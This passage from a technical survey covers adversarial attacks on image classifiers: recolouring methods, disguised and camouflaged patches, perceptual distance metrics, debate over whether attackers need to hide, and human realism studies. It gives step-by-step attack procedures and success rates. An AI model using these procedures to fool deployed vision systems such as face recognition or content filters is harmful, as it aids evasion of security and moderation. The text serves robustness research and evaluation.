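where X_L is the lightness, C the colourisation network, F the classifier, t the target label and J the loss for that label.

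Bad hints could still turn a road pink, so Bhattad and colleagues start with hints that fix the colours people would be sure about.

1. Blur the original chroma values slightly and sort the pixels into eight clusters of similar colour with k-means.
2. Run the colourisation network, which gives each pixel a probability for every possible colour, and compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p. If the network gives grey 90% and brown 10%, the entropy is 0.33. If both are equally likely, it is 0.69. Low entropy means that the colour is predictable, as for a road, and high entropy means that it is open, as for an umbrella.
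3. Take 50 hints from the original image, all from the k clusters with the lowest average entropy. The usual choice is k = 4.
4. Colour the image, classify it, follow the gradient back through both networks, and adjust the hints and the mask.
5. Repeat until the classifier gives the target label and its confidence has settled.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried adjusting the weights of the colourisation network instead of the hints. This was easier to optimise but gave unrealistic colours. Targeting the label "tench", a fish, turned a grey road under a car blue, and targeting "golf cart" turned the whole picture green. Classifiers evidently associate a label with the colours that usually surround the object.

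With fixed weights and k = 4, cAdv produced the target label on 99.8% to 100% of images from ten ImageNet classes against ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG19. Between 18% and 31% of its attacks transferred from one of these networks to another. The colourisation network and the initial hints limit the colours, but nothing caps the distance from the original image, and the largest change to any value averaged 0.45. Taking hints from more clusters (a higher k) keeps colours closer to the original and weakens the attack. After JPEG compression, 52.3% of cAdv images still fooled ResNet-50 at k = 1, compared with 38.2% at k = 8. More hints do not always improve realism. With 500 hints, it was difficult to match them while fooling the classifier, and the colours often became unrealistic.

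The attack may also exploit a gap in the training data. In photographs, colour mostly changes along edges, where brightness changes too. cAdv creates patches that differ from their surroundings in colour but not in brightness, and Bhattad and colleagues suspect that ImageNet classifiers were never trained on such patches.

### Natural Color Fool: colours from real scenes

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, argue that earlier attacks stayed too close to the original colours to transfer well. They took their colours from photographs. For each of ADE20K's 150 kinds of thing, they sorted the examples into 20 colour styles and kept the colours of one object per style, which gives a library of 3,000 sets of colours. The attack needs the gradients of a substitute model but no access to the real target:

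1. Segment the image and draw one of the 20 colour sets at random for each kind of thing in it.
2. Mix the sets in proportion to area. If sky fills 60% of the picture and a car 40%, the mixture is 60% colours from some real sky and 40% colours from some real car.
3. Compute the colour map that gives the whole image the mean and spread of the mixture.
4. Repeat for 50 random mixtures and keep the one that most favours a wrong label on the substitute.
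5. Adjust the map with 15 gradient steps, moving none of its matrix entries by more than 0.2.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 ten times and keep the best result.

The map in step 3 is

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H

where x is a pixel's Lab colour, μ the mean colour of the image, μ_H the mean of the mixture and T a 3 by 3 matrix. Along a single axis, T is just the ratio of the standard deviations. If b has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8 in the image, and −5 and 12 in the mixture, then T = 1.5 and a pixel with b = 18 moves to −5 + 1.5 × 8 = 7.

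This attack recolours the whole image by applying the same map to every pixel, although the contents of the regions guide the map. The map has the same twelve-number form that Chen and colleagues used. The mean and spread do not preserve which colours came from the sky and which from the car, so neither region is guaranteed to get the colours drawn for it, but the regions' colours stay coordinated because they all shift together.

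Yuan and colleagues recoloured images to fool ResNet-18 and measured how often other networks misclassified them. The rates include images that a network misclassifies even without an attack, and the second column shows how often that happens. ViT-S and DeiT-S are vision transformers.

| Tested on | Unaltered | ColorFool | cAdv | Natural Color Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (attacked) | 16.1% | 93.0% | 100% | 92.9% |
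| VGG-19 | 11.4% | 27.8% | 40.8% | 72.1% |
| Inception-v3 | 19.2% | 28.1% | 41.6% | 48.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 7.5% | 22.9% | 41.2% | 66.7% |
| ViT-S | 13.3% | 35.5% | 34.4% | 53.0% |
| DeiT-S | 5.8% | 9.2% | 30.4% | 32.8% |

Recolouring achieves part of this success without any search. In a related test with Inception-v3 as the substitute, ResNet-50 misclassified 7.5% of unaltered images and 24.2% of images recoloured with randomly chosen library colours. Keeping the best of 50 random mixtures raised the error rate to 33.0%, and the full method raised it to 47.7%.

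Greyscale conversion separates the attacks that keep lightness fixed from those that don't. Yuan and colleagues made images on Inception-v3 and tested them on VGG-19, with and without the conversion:

| Images | Errors in colour | Errors in greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11.4% | 26.7% |
| cAdv | 23.4% | 27.8% |
| ColorFool | 31.8% | 31.1% |
| ReColorAdv | 19.9% | 34.4% |
| Natural Color Fool | 57.7% | 37.9% |

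When error rates are compared with those on the unaltered images, the conversion removes almost all of cAdv's effect and most of ColorFool's, but ReColorAdv adds about eight points with or without the conversion.

### Later attacks and stronger classifiers

Transfer is much weaker against more accurate networks. In *GLoFool*, Agarla and Cavallaro (2024) made images using ResNet-18 and tested them on ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, and DeiT-B, a vision transformer. ColorFool's images changed the label in 3.3% of cases on ConvNeXt-L and 6.8% on DeiT-B, and Natural Color Fool's in 18.3% and 32.7%. Even when run directly against ConvNeXt-L, ColorFool succeeded on only 50.7% of images and Natural Color Fool on 56.8%.

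Their own attack, GLoFool, is harder to resist. It applies ordinary photo filters to the whole picture, then shifts the chroma of each region separately. Its stronger version succeeded on 90.6% of images against ConvNeXt-L. On ResNet-18, region shifts alone changed 93.8% of labels and filters alone 89.5%, but the filtered images transferred better to Inception-v3, at 27.6% against 18.2%. Images made on Inception-v3 and DeiT-B followed the same pattern. Those made on ConvNeXt-L did not, though there the region shifts had also moved the colours further than the filters had. The filters' advantage in transfer on the other three models fits the earlier results, in which the hue and saturation attack and Natural Color Fool, which both change the whole image by one rule, transferred better than ColorFool.

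Recolouring attacks have since become faster. In *Fast-ColorFool*, Zhang, Han, Cui and colleagues (2025) first try complementary colours, from the opposite side of the colour wheel, then accumulate shifts in a and b. On ImageNet they report a 95.2% success rate with an average of 177 queries, and a transfer rate of 49.5%, averaged over AlexNet, two ResNets and ViT-B/16.

Much of the newest work on unrestricted attacks has moved from colour to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *ObjectAdv*, Zhao, Liang and colleagues (2026) use one to alter only the main object, and re-test the older attacks for comparison. Natural Color Fool images made on ResNet-50 fooled VGG-19 72.2% of the time and three vision transformers 27% to 38% of the time. Averaged over all six networks, including ResNet-50, Natural Color Fool succeeded 54.6% of the time, about the same as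 *ObjectAdv*'s 54.3%.

When Zhao, Liang and colleagues counted only images with a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 22 decibels, Natural Color Fool's average fell to 0.8%, while the new attack's was 50.4%. This ratio is −20 log₁₀ of the root-mean-square change in pixel values, so the threshold allows a change of about 0.08. That is equivalent to an L2 ball with a radius of about 31 for a 224 by 224 image, and it excludes even a uniform brightening by 0.1. The 0.8% confirms that Natural Color Fool's images are far from the originals, as its designers intended, but it is not evidence about whether their colours are plausible.

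### What counts as a plausible colour

ColorFool depends on accurate segmentation. If the network labels part of a face as wall, that part gets the wall's colour shift, and if it draws a boundary slightly too far in, a rim of skin changes colour with the background. Natural Color Fool is less sensitive to such mistakes because the segmentation only influences a colour mapping that is applied to the whole image. Yuan and colleagues tried three segmentation networks, and the error rate on ResNet-50 ranged from 61.1% to 66.7%. They compared only success rates, though, and segmentation mistakes may harm a picture's appearance more than the attack.

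Colours that are plausible individually can also look wrong together. Evening sunlight tints grass, water and buildings alike, but ColorFool chooses the colour shift for each independently, so it may put a midday sky over golden grass and a violet house. cAdv colours the whole picture at once, which ought to help, but Yuan and colleagues found that local colour anomalies were likely, and Zhao, Liang and colleagues show an example with unnatural colours. Fazlija and colleagues showed human raters images from attacks including cAdv and Natural Color Fool.

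The hardest problem is that there is no agreed limit on what counts as "plausible". ColorFool's ranges are exact, but its choice of four sensitive categories is a judgement, and Yuan and colleagues object that it rests on the designers' intuition. cAdv is limited by what a particular colourisation network tends to produce. Natural Color Fool's library has only 20 colour sets per category, and its limit of 0.2 applies to the distance from a map that may itself change the picture drastically. A defender claiming resistance to plausible recolouring has no equivalent of ε to state, and attacks based on different definitions of plausibility can't be compared at equal strength.

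GLoFool moves each region's chroma by at most a radius d, which grows over the trials to a maximum of 64 or 128 units, depending on the version. This gives the attack a measurable limit, but the same d applies to a face and a wall, so the limit no longer depends on what the region shows.

A measure from outside research on classifiers suggests how to have both. Nii, Waseda and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Color Naturalness Breaker*, wanted to stop people from colourising greyscale pictures without permission, and needed a score for how wrong a colour looks on a given object. For each of 3,032 labels they fitted three clusters to the chroma values found in ImageNet photographs. The main part of the score is the squared distance from a pixel's chroma z to a cluster's centre m, measured against the cluster's spread S:

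(z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m)

Suppose b has a standard deviation of 10 for grass and 40 for walls. A colour 20 units from the centre scores 4 on grass and 0.25 on a wall. The full score weights the three clusters by how well they fit, takes a logarithm, adds a penalty for a wrong hue and averages over all labelled pixels.

A threat model could cap this score, so that the limit on recolouring would depend on the image's content. The labels would still come from automatic segmentation, and each pixel would still be checked only against its own label, so a midday sky over golden grass would pass. Nii and colleagues evaluated the score on 40 images and left studies with human viewers to future work.

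## What perceptibility and realism mean for these attacks

A beige wall that an attacker has recoloured blue can look natural in a photograph, but anyone who saw the original beside it would notice the change. Papers describe attacks as imperceptible, unnoticeable, natural or stealthy, often without saying whether they mean that the altered image looks natural on its own or that people can't tell it from the original. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues use "unnoticeable" to mean that people still perceive the same shapes in the same places and that the colours look natural, so the blue wall would qualify.

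Four properties need separating:

- Perceptibility is whether a viewer who sees the original and the attacked image can tell them apart.
- Realism is whether a viewer who sees only the attacked image takes it for an unmodified one.
- Label preservation is whether people still give the attacked image its original label.
- Suspicion is whether people who come across the image or object where the attacker uses it think that something is wrong.

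Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers along similar lines in 2018. In their scheme, "indistinguishable" changes are imperceptible, "content-preserving" changes must keep the label, and "non-suspicious" inputs must look to a person like real inputs. The last category treats realism and suspicion as a single property, although they can vary separately. A genuine photograph of a man in a balaclava outside a bank is both realistic and suspicious, while an obviously edited picture on a joke website is neither.

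Gilmer and colleagues also point out that perceptibility depends on the viewer as well as the images. Someone with plenty of time and a reason to look for differences will find more of them.

### A sticker, a wall and two bananas

| Change | Visible beside the original | Looks unmodified alone | Keeps its label | Arouses suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a stop sign | Yes | Usually, as real signs collect stickers | Yes, if the sign stays legible | Rarely in a driver, perhaps in a road inspector |
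| Beige wall turned blue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in someone who knows the room |
| Yellow banana turned blue | Yes | No | Almost certainly | Not in an advertisement, but certainly in a fruit warehouse |
| Toaster-like patch next to a banana | Yes | Only if it is a real sticker | Debatable | Little on a kitchen table |

All four changes are perceptible, so perceptibility doesn't distinguish them. The answers to the other questions depend partly on whether the attacker edits the image file or the physical scene. If someone puts a real sticker on a sign, a photograph of it is unmodified, so a viewer can only ask whether the sign has been tampered with.

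The correct label is hardest to decide for the toaster patch. The patch that Brown and colleagues printed changed the classifier's answer from "banana" to "toaster", but the picture did contain a toaster of sorts, so the classifier was arguably not clearly wrong. The image keeps its label under Fazlija and colleagues' definition as long as "banana" is the answer people give most often, which seems likely with a small patch. If the patch filled most of the picture, people might well answer "toaster", as the classifier did.

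Part of the difficulty comes from allowing only one label per image. Brown and colleagues expected a program that labels each object separately to call the patch a toaster and still find the banana. The only dispute would then be whether a picture of a toaster counts as a toaster. But an ordinary picture of a toaster had much less effect on the classifier than the patch did, so the classifier was not simply reporting a second object.

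### Structural similarity

Asking people is slow, so researchers often use a formula instead. The three most relevant here compare the attacked image with the original, so they can estimate perceptibility but cannot measure realism, label preservation or suspicion.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows at the same place in both images. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average brightness of the two windows, σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations, and σ₁₂ their covariance, the score for the window is

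[2μ₁μ₂ / (μ₁² + μ₂²)] × [2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)]

apart from two small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the image is the average over all windows. Take a window with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding 0.1 to every pixel leaves the pattern intact and gives a score of 0.98. Adding or subtracting 0.1 at random leaves the average alone but disturbs the pattern, and the score is 0.67.

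SSIM therefore separates brightening from grain, but it is poor at detecting patches because it averages over the whole picture. With windows of 11 by 11 pixels, a 39 by 39 patch on a 224 by 224 image touches about 5% of them. Even if all of those scored zero, the image would score about 0.95, not far below the slight brightening. Programs also often compute SSIM on greyscale copies, so a recolouring that keeps every grey value the same scores a perfect 1, even if the colours look garish.

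### The CIEDE2000 colour difference

CIEDE2000 is the International Commission on Illumination's later correction to straight-line distance in Lab. For two colours it is

ΔE = √[ (ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R ]

where ΔL, ΔC and ΔH are the differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue. The weights S_L, S_C and S_H vary with the colours, and R corrects for an interaction between colourfulness and hue. All of them come from large studies of human viewers. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rule of thumb for reading the result. People cannot see a difference below 1, need to look closely between 1 and 2, and notice it at a glance between 2 and 10. Above 10, they see two different colours.

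ColorFool could change a wall's Lab colour from (70, 0, 10) to (70, −20, −20), a CIEDE2000 difference (ΔE) of about 26. The metric correctly registers a large change, but it does not measure whether the blue wall looks natural. A banana recoloured unnaturally could have the same ΔE.

The formula also compares one pixel at a time, so the arrangement of the changes doesn't affect the score. To score a whole image, researchers usually take the L2 norm of all the pixel differences. A 39 by 39 patch with a ΔE of 50 at every pixel scores about 1,950, and so does a tint with a ΔE of 8.7 over the entire 224 by 224 picture.

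### LPIPS: distance between network features

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares a neural network's responses to the two images. (The "patch" in the name is just a small piece of an image.) Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute it as follows:

1. Run each image through a convolutional network and record its features, the numbers that its layers produce at each position.
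2. At every position, rescale the list of features to length 1.
3. Divide each layer's numbers by the square root of its number of positions, so that large layers do not dominate.
4. Join everything into one long list φ(x), and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

If a position has the features (3, 4), step 2 turns them into (0.6, 0.8). Doubling both features leaves the rescaled list the same, so it adds nothing to the distance. Changing them to (4, 3) gives (0.8, 0.6) after rescaling, which is 0.28 away. The original version of LPIPS also weights the features to fit people's judgements of similarity, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out.

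LPIPS responds to texture and shape as well as colour, and *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* cites its creators' finding that it matches human judgement better than SSIM does. But it still dilutes the effect of a patch, because each layer's part of the squared distance is an average over positions. A change at 3% of positions can therefore contribute at most 3% of the maximum. Deeper layers dilute the patch less because each position there draws on a wider area of the picture. LPIPS registers a colour shift only to the extent that the network's features depend on colour.

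Laidlaw and Feizi used LPIPS in 2019 to argue that an attacker can add colour changes with little effect on perceptibility. They combined ReColorAdv with ordinary L-infinity noise and varied the limit on each. Adding the colour changes barely raised the LPIPS distance, and sometimes lowered it, but the error rate rose sharply. For a given error rate, combining the two gave the smallest distance. In a related test, a norm-trained CIFAR-10 network had 30.6% accuracy under noise alone and 8.9% under noise and recolouring together.

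The finding could mean that people hardly notice a smooth colour shift, or that LPIPS fails to detect it. LPIPS rescales the features, which discards how strongly the network responds at each position, so some brightness changes may barely change the distance even though a viewer comparing the two pictures would see them. Only a test with people can distinguish between these explanations.

### Attacks that keep colour difference small

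An attacker can also build a measure of this kind into the search. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) does this with CIEDE2000. It shows that random noise of up to 15 steps on a flat green square is visible in the green channel but not in the blue, so an attack that minimises RGB distance avoids large changes that nobody would see.

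Their first method, PerC-C&W, takes Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises the L2 distance plus a penalty for failing to fool the network, and replaces the L2 distance with the total colour difference. The second, PerC-AL, alternates between two kinds of step:

1. If the network does not yet give the target label, change the pixels in the direction that makes the label more likely.
2. If it does, change them in the direction that reduces the colour difference.
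3. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the successful image with the smallest colour difference.

The image therefore crosses back and forth over the boundary between the two labels and settles close to the original. The table gives results for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels, where each attack had its largest budget. Every attack succeeded on every image. DDN is an efficient attack that looks for the smallest L2 change.

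| Attack | L2 | Largest change, out of 255 | Total colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.92 | 8.5 | 114.4 |
| DDN | 0.82 | 7.6 | 111.7 |
| PerC-C&W | 1.22 | 15.6 | 67.8 |
| PerC-AL | 1.13 | 17.0 | 57.1 |

PerC-AL halved the total colour difference, from 111.7 to 57.1, while making larger changes in RGB, with a peak of about four times the usual ImageNet limit. The practical benefit here is doubtful because, spread over all the pixels, these totals give a typical ΔE of about 0.4 and 0.2, both below what people can see. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method matters less when the changes are small. When they required the wrong label to win by a wide margin in an untargeted attack, the typical ΔE was about 0.8 for the two older methods and 0.4 for PerC-AL. Individual pixels can be well above the average, and Zhao and colleagues judged by eye that the older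 attacks left visible blemishes in the published examples.

The PerC-AL paper reports that its changes remain visible in smooth areas of dull colour, such as a grey sky. SSIM-based attacks have trouble with smooth areas in general because they hide changes in texture. A version of PerC-AL that also favours textured areas moved more of the change into them.

*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) objects that the colour-distance version of Carlini and Wagner's attack does not produce unrestricted adversarial examples, because the change it computes is still norm-bounded. This depends partly on how "unrestricted" is defined, since the attack minimises a norm of colour differences but sets no limit on RGB values. The attack is certainly closer to ordinary noise than to recolouring, because it can change each pixel independently.

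### Attacks limited by LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a threat model that contained every imperceptible change. In principle it would consist of all images within some distance ε* of the original, where distance means how different two images look to people. The threshold ε* might vary from image to image. Nobody can compute that distance, so they use LPIPS instead, with a fixed limit ε.

Ordinary PGD does not carry over easily, because finding the best step and projecting back inside the limit are both hard when a neural network defines the distance. One of their attacks approximates both operations. The stronger one, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack, avoids projection by maximising

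(lead of the best wrong label) − λ · max(0, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The program adjusts λ until it finds a misclassified image within the limit.

On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the ImageNet classes, this attack reduced accuracy to 2.4% for the most resistant classifier tested. It also fooled a classifier on images on which both an L2 attack and an attack that moves pixels slightly sideways had failed.

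LPIPS uses a neural network, as do the classifiers under attack, so a search limited by LPIPS may find images that look different to people but that LPIPS rates as similar. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore asked online participants how perceptible seven kinds of attack were, at several strengths each, and found that LPIPS correlated well with the answers.

The threat model includes mild recolouring, such as ReColorAdv within its usual limits, but leaves out most of what makes patches and region-by-region recolouring distinctive. Laidlaw and colleagues say that patches can fall outside it because people can see them, and a wall recoloured from beige to blue is just as visible.

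### Patches that look like flowers

Some researchers have tried to make patches less conspicuous by disguising them as ordinary objects. Brown and colleagues kept one patch close to a picture of a peace sign, but it then had to be much larger to fool the classifier.

Doan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, searched among generated pictures of flowers instead. They trained a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces pictures and the other tries to tell them from real ones, on 945 flower photographs from the web. The finished generator turns any list of 128 random numbers into a flower. The attack searches for a good list:

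1. Draw 128 numbers at random and generate a flower.
2. Cut away the flower's background and paste the flower into the lower right corner of a batch of images.
3. Run the classifier and compute a loss that falls as the target label becomes more likely and the original labels less likely.
4. Follow the gradient back through the generator, and shift the 128 numbers slightly to reduce the loss.
5. Repeat, and when the flower works on enough of the batch, test it on other images.

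The generator never changes, so every candidate still looks like a flower. Flowers found using only 100 images made VGG-16, Inception-v3 and WideResNet-50 give the target label to 94% to 95% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Pasting in randomly chosen ordinary flowers, covering about 20% of the picture, raised the error rate on 1,000 images only from 21.1% to 30.5%, counting any wrong label. The target labels in the main examples were custard apple, artichoke, pineapple and conch. Three of these are plants, which may have made the task easier for a flower, although Doan and colleagues say they chose targets at random.

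They then asked 250 people which patches looked natural. Of these, 90.0% chose the flowers, 12.0% chose Brown and colleagues' patches, and 0.4% chose LaVAN patches. In a second study of the same size, 89.6% chose the generated flowers and 97.2% chose real ones.

These judgements are of the patches on their own, and a realistic flower can still look wrong in a photograph. A large blossom in the corner of a picture of a bullet train would look pasted in. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that flowers may look out of place and leave blending them into the scene to future work. This matters less for a printed sticker, since people wear flowers and put them on things.

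Natural-looking patches also need to be larger. The flowers had to cover at least about 10% of the picture to work well. When Doan and colleagues let the generator change too, so that its output no longer had to look like a flower, patches covering 2% of the picture produced the target label 98.1% of the time, compared with 74.1% for LaVAN patches of that size.

### Patches that match what they cover

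Williams and Li (2023), in *CamoPatch*, tried to reduce the patch's perceptibility by making it resemble the pixels underneath. Their query attack builds a 40 by 40 patch from 100 overlapping, semi-transparent circles. Seven numbers describe each circle: two for its centre, one for its radius, three for its colour and one for its transparency.

The program makes small random changes to the circles and, on every fifth query, tries a new position. Until the classifier makes an error, the program favours changes that bring the classifier closer to one. After that, it accepts a change only if the classifier is still wrong and the patch is closer in L2 distance to what it covers. Early in the search, it sometimes accepts a worse position to avoid getting stuck.

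The table compares CamoPatch with Croce and colleagues' random search, at the same patch size and with 10,000 queries for each image.

| Classifier | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, CamoPatch | Accuracy, random search | Distance, CamoPatch | Distance, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.4% | 9.7% | 6.8% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 10.0% | 15.9% | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.9% | 8.0% | 19.0% | 0.09 | 0.71 |
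| ResNet-50, norm-trained | 64.0% | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.15 | 0.74 |

Camouflaged patches did not need to be larger, and on most networks they succeeded as often. The distances are too small to be plain L2 distances over 4,800 values. They seem to be typical differences per value, in which case 0.09 is about 23 steps out of 255, still far more than the usual L-infinity limit. The norm-trained network was no harder to fool, but the patch had to differ more from its surroundings.

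A camouflaged patch fits only one place in one image, so an attacker cannot print it and use it elsewhere, as they could with a flower patch. The attack also uses its whole query budget because it keeps improving the camouflage after it has succeeded. Williams and Li write that people find such patches difficult to perceive, but they support this with pixel distances and example images and did not test it on viewers.

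### Does an attacker need to hide?

All this effort assumes that visibility is a problem for the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues, Brown and colleagues, and Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, doubt that it usually is. Put together, their argument runs:

1. The attacker wants the machine to make an error. Hiding the change from people is worthwhile only if it helps with that.
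2. Many classifiers run without anyone checking each input.
3. People who do see the change may not recognise it as an attack. Brown and colleagues suggest they might take a patch for art, and Hayes suggests they might take it for natural corruption or noise.
4. Large visible changes can be more effective than hidden ones, especially against a model trained to resist small changes.
5. So attackers will often prefer visible changes, and a defence against small ones alone is not enough.

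Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case. They found many cases where subtlety would help, but in those an attacker who could not make a subtle change would make a more obvious one.

The argument is strongest where no person is checking the input. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone through its face recognition can show the camera anything. Somebody who streams a boxing match illegally has to get past a program that looks for copyrighted video, but viewers will accept odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. A person who uploads humiliating pictures of someone else past an automatic filter needs to keep the victim recognisable. In the last two cases the change must preserve the content, but it can be as visible as the attacker likes, so even a strong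 colour filter would be acceptable.

Human review changes what an attack must achieve, but the attack seldom has to be imperceptible. For example, guards may watch an entrance where cameras search for banned people whose faces the guards do not know. An intruder can then wear any disguise that looks like a real, mostly uncovered face. The guards have no original to compare it with, so the disguise only has to avoid suspicion. If the intruder must instead pass as a particular person and a guard checks the match, the disguise has to fool the guard as well, and a good prosthetic mask is better than patterned glasses that fool only the software.

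When an attack preserves the true label, a person who reviews the input later can defeat it by reading the label correctly. A bank teller can still see the true sum on an altered cheque that a machine reads as a larger one, and will reverse the payment. A driver who alters a number plate so that a machine misreads it only makes it more likely that a person will look at the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues think such a driver would do better with fake mud or a spray that overexposes the plate, because either would leave the reviewer nothing to read.

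Premise 2 is therefore an empirical claim about each system, and premise 3 needs more support than it has. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Hayes offers evidence of how people interpret a patch when they see one. People would surely react differently to a sticker on a lamp post than to one on a passport photograph.

One reply is that hiding an attack is useful even when it isn't essential. Gilmer and colleagues themselves mention that a subtle attack is easier to deny and may work for longer before anybody notices. A conspicuous patch that works on every image is also easy for a defender to collect and train on.

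Premise 4 raises another difficulty for patch research, because an attacker who need not hide may not need an adversarial patch either. Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a stop sign, or putting a bag over it, takes no expertise and works on every classifier. An attacker can also submit ordinary photographs until the classifier gets one wrong. Patches still have an advantage when the attacker wants a particular wrong label or wants to repeat the same error. In a dissenting passage of the same paper, Goodfellow argues that it matters for security whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models.

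A program may still detect a change that nobody sees. Hayes used a saliency map, which estimates how much each pixel influences the label. In ordinary photographs the influential pixels are fairly scattered, but a patch produces a dense cluster. Hayes's defence finds such clusters, blanks them out and classifies what is left. On VGG-19 it restored the right answer for 94% to 98% of targeted attacks when the patches covered 2% of the picture, but for at most 15% when the patches covered a quarter. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74.2% to 65.4%.

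Hayes then tested an attacker who knew of the defence and scattered the altered pixels, still 2% of the total, over the whole image. The defence restored only 4.6% of the answers, but the attack was no longer a patch and could not have been printed on a sticker. An attacker who keeps to a compact patch may need to hide it from software even when no person is looking.

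## How people rate recoloured images

Viewers easily notice a toaster-like patch beside a banana, and few patch designers claim otherwise. Designers of recolouring attacks, however, often claim that people will take their images for ordinary photographs. Testing this claim about realism requires showing the images to people.

### Forced choices and an automatic score

Bhattad and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge images made by cAdv, an attack that steers a colourisation network. For comparison, the team included an L-infinity noise attack similar to PGD, at three strengths. Workers saw an attacked image and an unaltered one for three seconds, then picked the more realistic one. The test used 200 attacked images per attack, and 598 workers completed at least one round. Each attack's score was the share of trials in which workers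 chose the attacked image, so 50% meant they could not tell which was real.

| Attack | Largest change to any value, average | Attacked image chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.05 | 49.7% |
| Noise, higher limit | 0.21 | 35.5% |
| Noise, highest limit | 0.35 | 33.2% |
| cAdv, hints from two clusters | 0.49 | 43.7% |
| cAdv, hints from four clusters | 0.45 | 47.3% |
| cAdv, hints from eight clusters | 0.43 | 47.6% |

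Bhattad and colleagues concluded that workers struggled to tell cAdv's images from real ones. The workers certainly preferred cAdv's images to those with strong noise, even though cAdv's largest changes were bigger. The comparison slightly favours cAdv, because the strongest noise changed the images more by L2 distance.

The scores near 50% are weaker evidence than they look. At least ten workers judged each of 600 pairs per attack, giving at least 6,000 judgements per attack. If these were independent, pure guessing would score within about 1.3 percentage points of 50% in 95% of such studies. The usual version of cAdv, with four clusters, scored 2.7 points below 50%, so workers probably did notice something.

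The test was also insensitive. The strongest noise changed a typical value by about 0.12, which makes a photograph visibly grainy, yet workers still chose the noisy image a third of the time. One likely reason is that 200 attacked images formed 600 different pairs, so workers must often have compared an attacked image with a photograph of something else. Their choices then depended on the subject. With the faintest noise, they chose attacked pictures of mergansers (a kind of duck) 75% of the time and attacked pictures of photocopiers 27% of the time. Such choices cancel out in the average and pull it towards 50%, however visible the attack is.

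Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues measured the quality of ColorFool's images with NIMA, a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a photograph's quality, instead of asking people. On ImageNet, unaltered images scored 5.23 and ColorFool's images 5.24. On their photographs of private scenes, the originals scored 5.02 and ColorFool's images 5.22. The team concluded that the attack does not reduce perceived quality.

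A control run by Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues undermines NIMA as a test of realism. They scored a version of ColorFool that has no natural colour ranges and can turn a face green. They describe this version's colours as unrealistic, yet it did as well as the standard version, scoring 5.24 on both ImageNet and the private scenes. NIMA was trained on photographs rated for aesthetic appeal, and vivid colours may appeal to such raters whether or not they suit the object.

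Other researchers instead tested whether people could notice the changes. Laidlaw and colleagues showed participants an original image and an attacked version for one second each, in random order with a short blank between them, and asked whether the two were the same. They tested seven attacks, including ReColorAdv. To measure false alarms, they also showed pairs of identical images, which participants called different 4.1% of the time. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) reports a human test of an attack that moves an image's colours slightly sideways and leaves its brightness in place. Participants could not distinguish most of the results from the originals. But these shifts are small, so we can learn little from this test about attacks that turn a beige wall blue.

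### Rating one image at a time

Fazlija and colleagues designed a stricter test. Participants saw one image at a time, without the original beside it, so the ratings measure realism. The team collected complete answers from 346 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. Each participant rated images from one attack. The hue and saturation attack had 74 raters, cAdv and Natural Color Fool had 61 each, and three attacks that use diffusion models had 50 each.

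1. Participants first took a colour-vision test. They had to read five plates of coloured dots correctly, including one with no digit in it.
2. They then read an explanation of common edits and looked at six pairs of images. They had to pick the edited image in at least five pairs. The team had made these edits by hand in a photo editor, so the pairs did not teach participants what any particular attack looks like.
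3. In the main part, they rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 attacked images in random order. The scale ran from −2 (definitely modified) through 0 (unsure) to +2 (definitely real).
4. Six further images checked their attention. Three were badly corrupted photographs, which deserved a low rating, and three contained a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The team excluded anyone who failed two or more.

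The checks removed many of the 128 people invited to the first study. Seventeen failed the colour-vision test, 16 the comprehension test and 5 the attention checks. Another 16 left early or had technical problems. Some of those who failed the colour-vision test probably hadn't read the instructions, since they never chose the option for a plate without a digit.

The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose a model with this training so that an attack would have to exceed the usual norm limits to succeed. They ran each attack on 2,966 ImageNet photographs, at most three per class, each showing a single labelled object and no obvious editing. Participants saw only attacked images that had fooled the network.

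### Why finding no difference does not show equality

An attack is realistic if people rate its images about the same as genuine photographs. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because it measures how surprising the data would be if the two average ratings were equal, and a small or noisy study rarely produces surprising data. A researcher who took "no significant difference" as proof of equality could make an unrealistic attack look realistic by surveying very few people.

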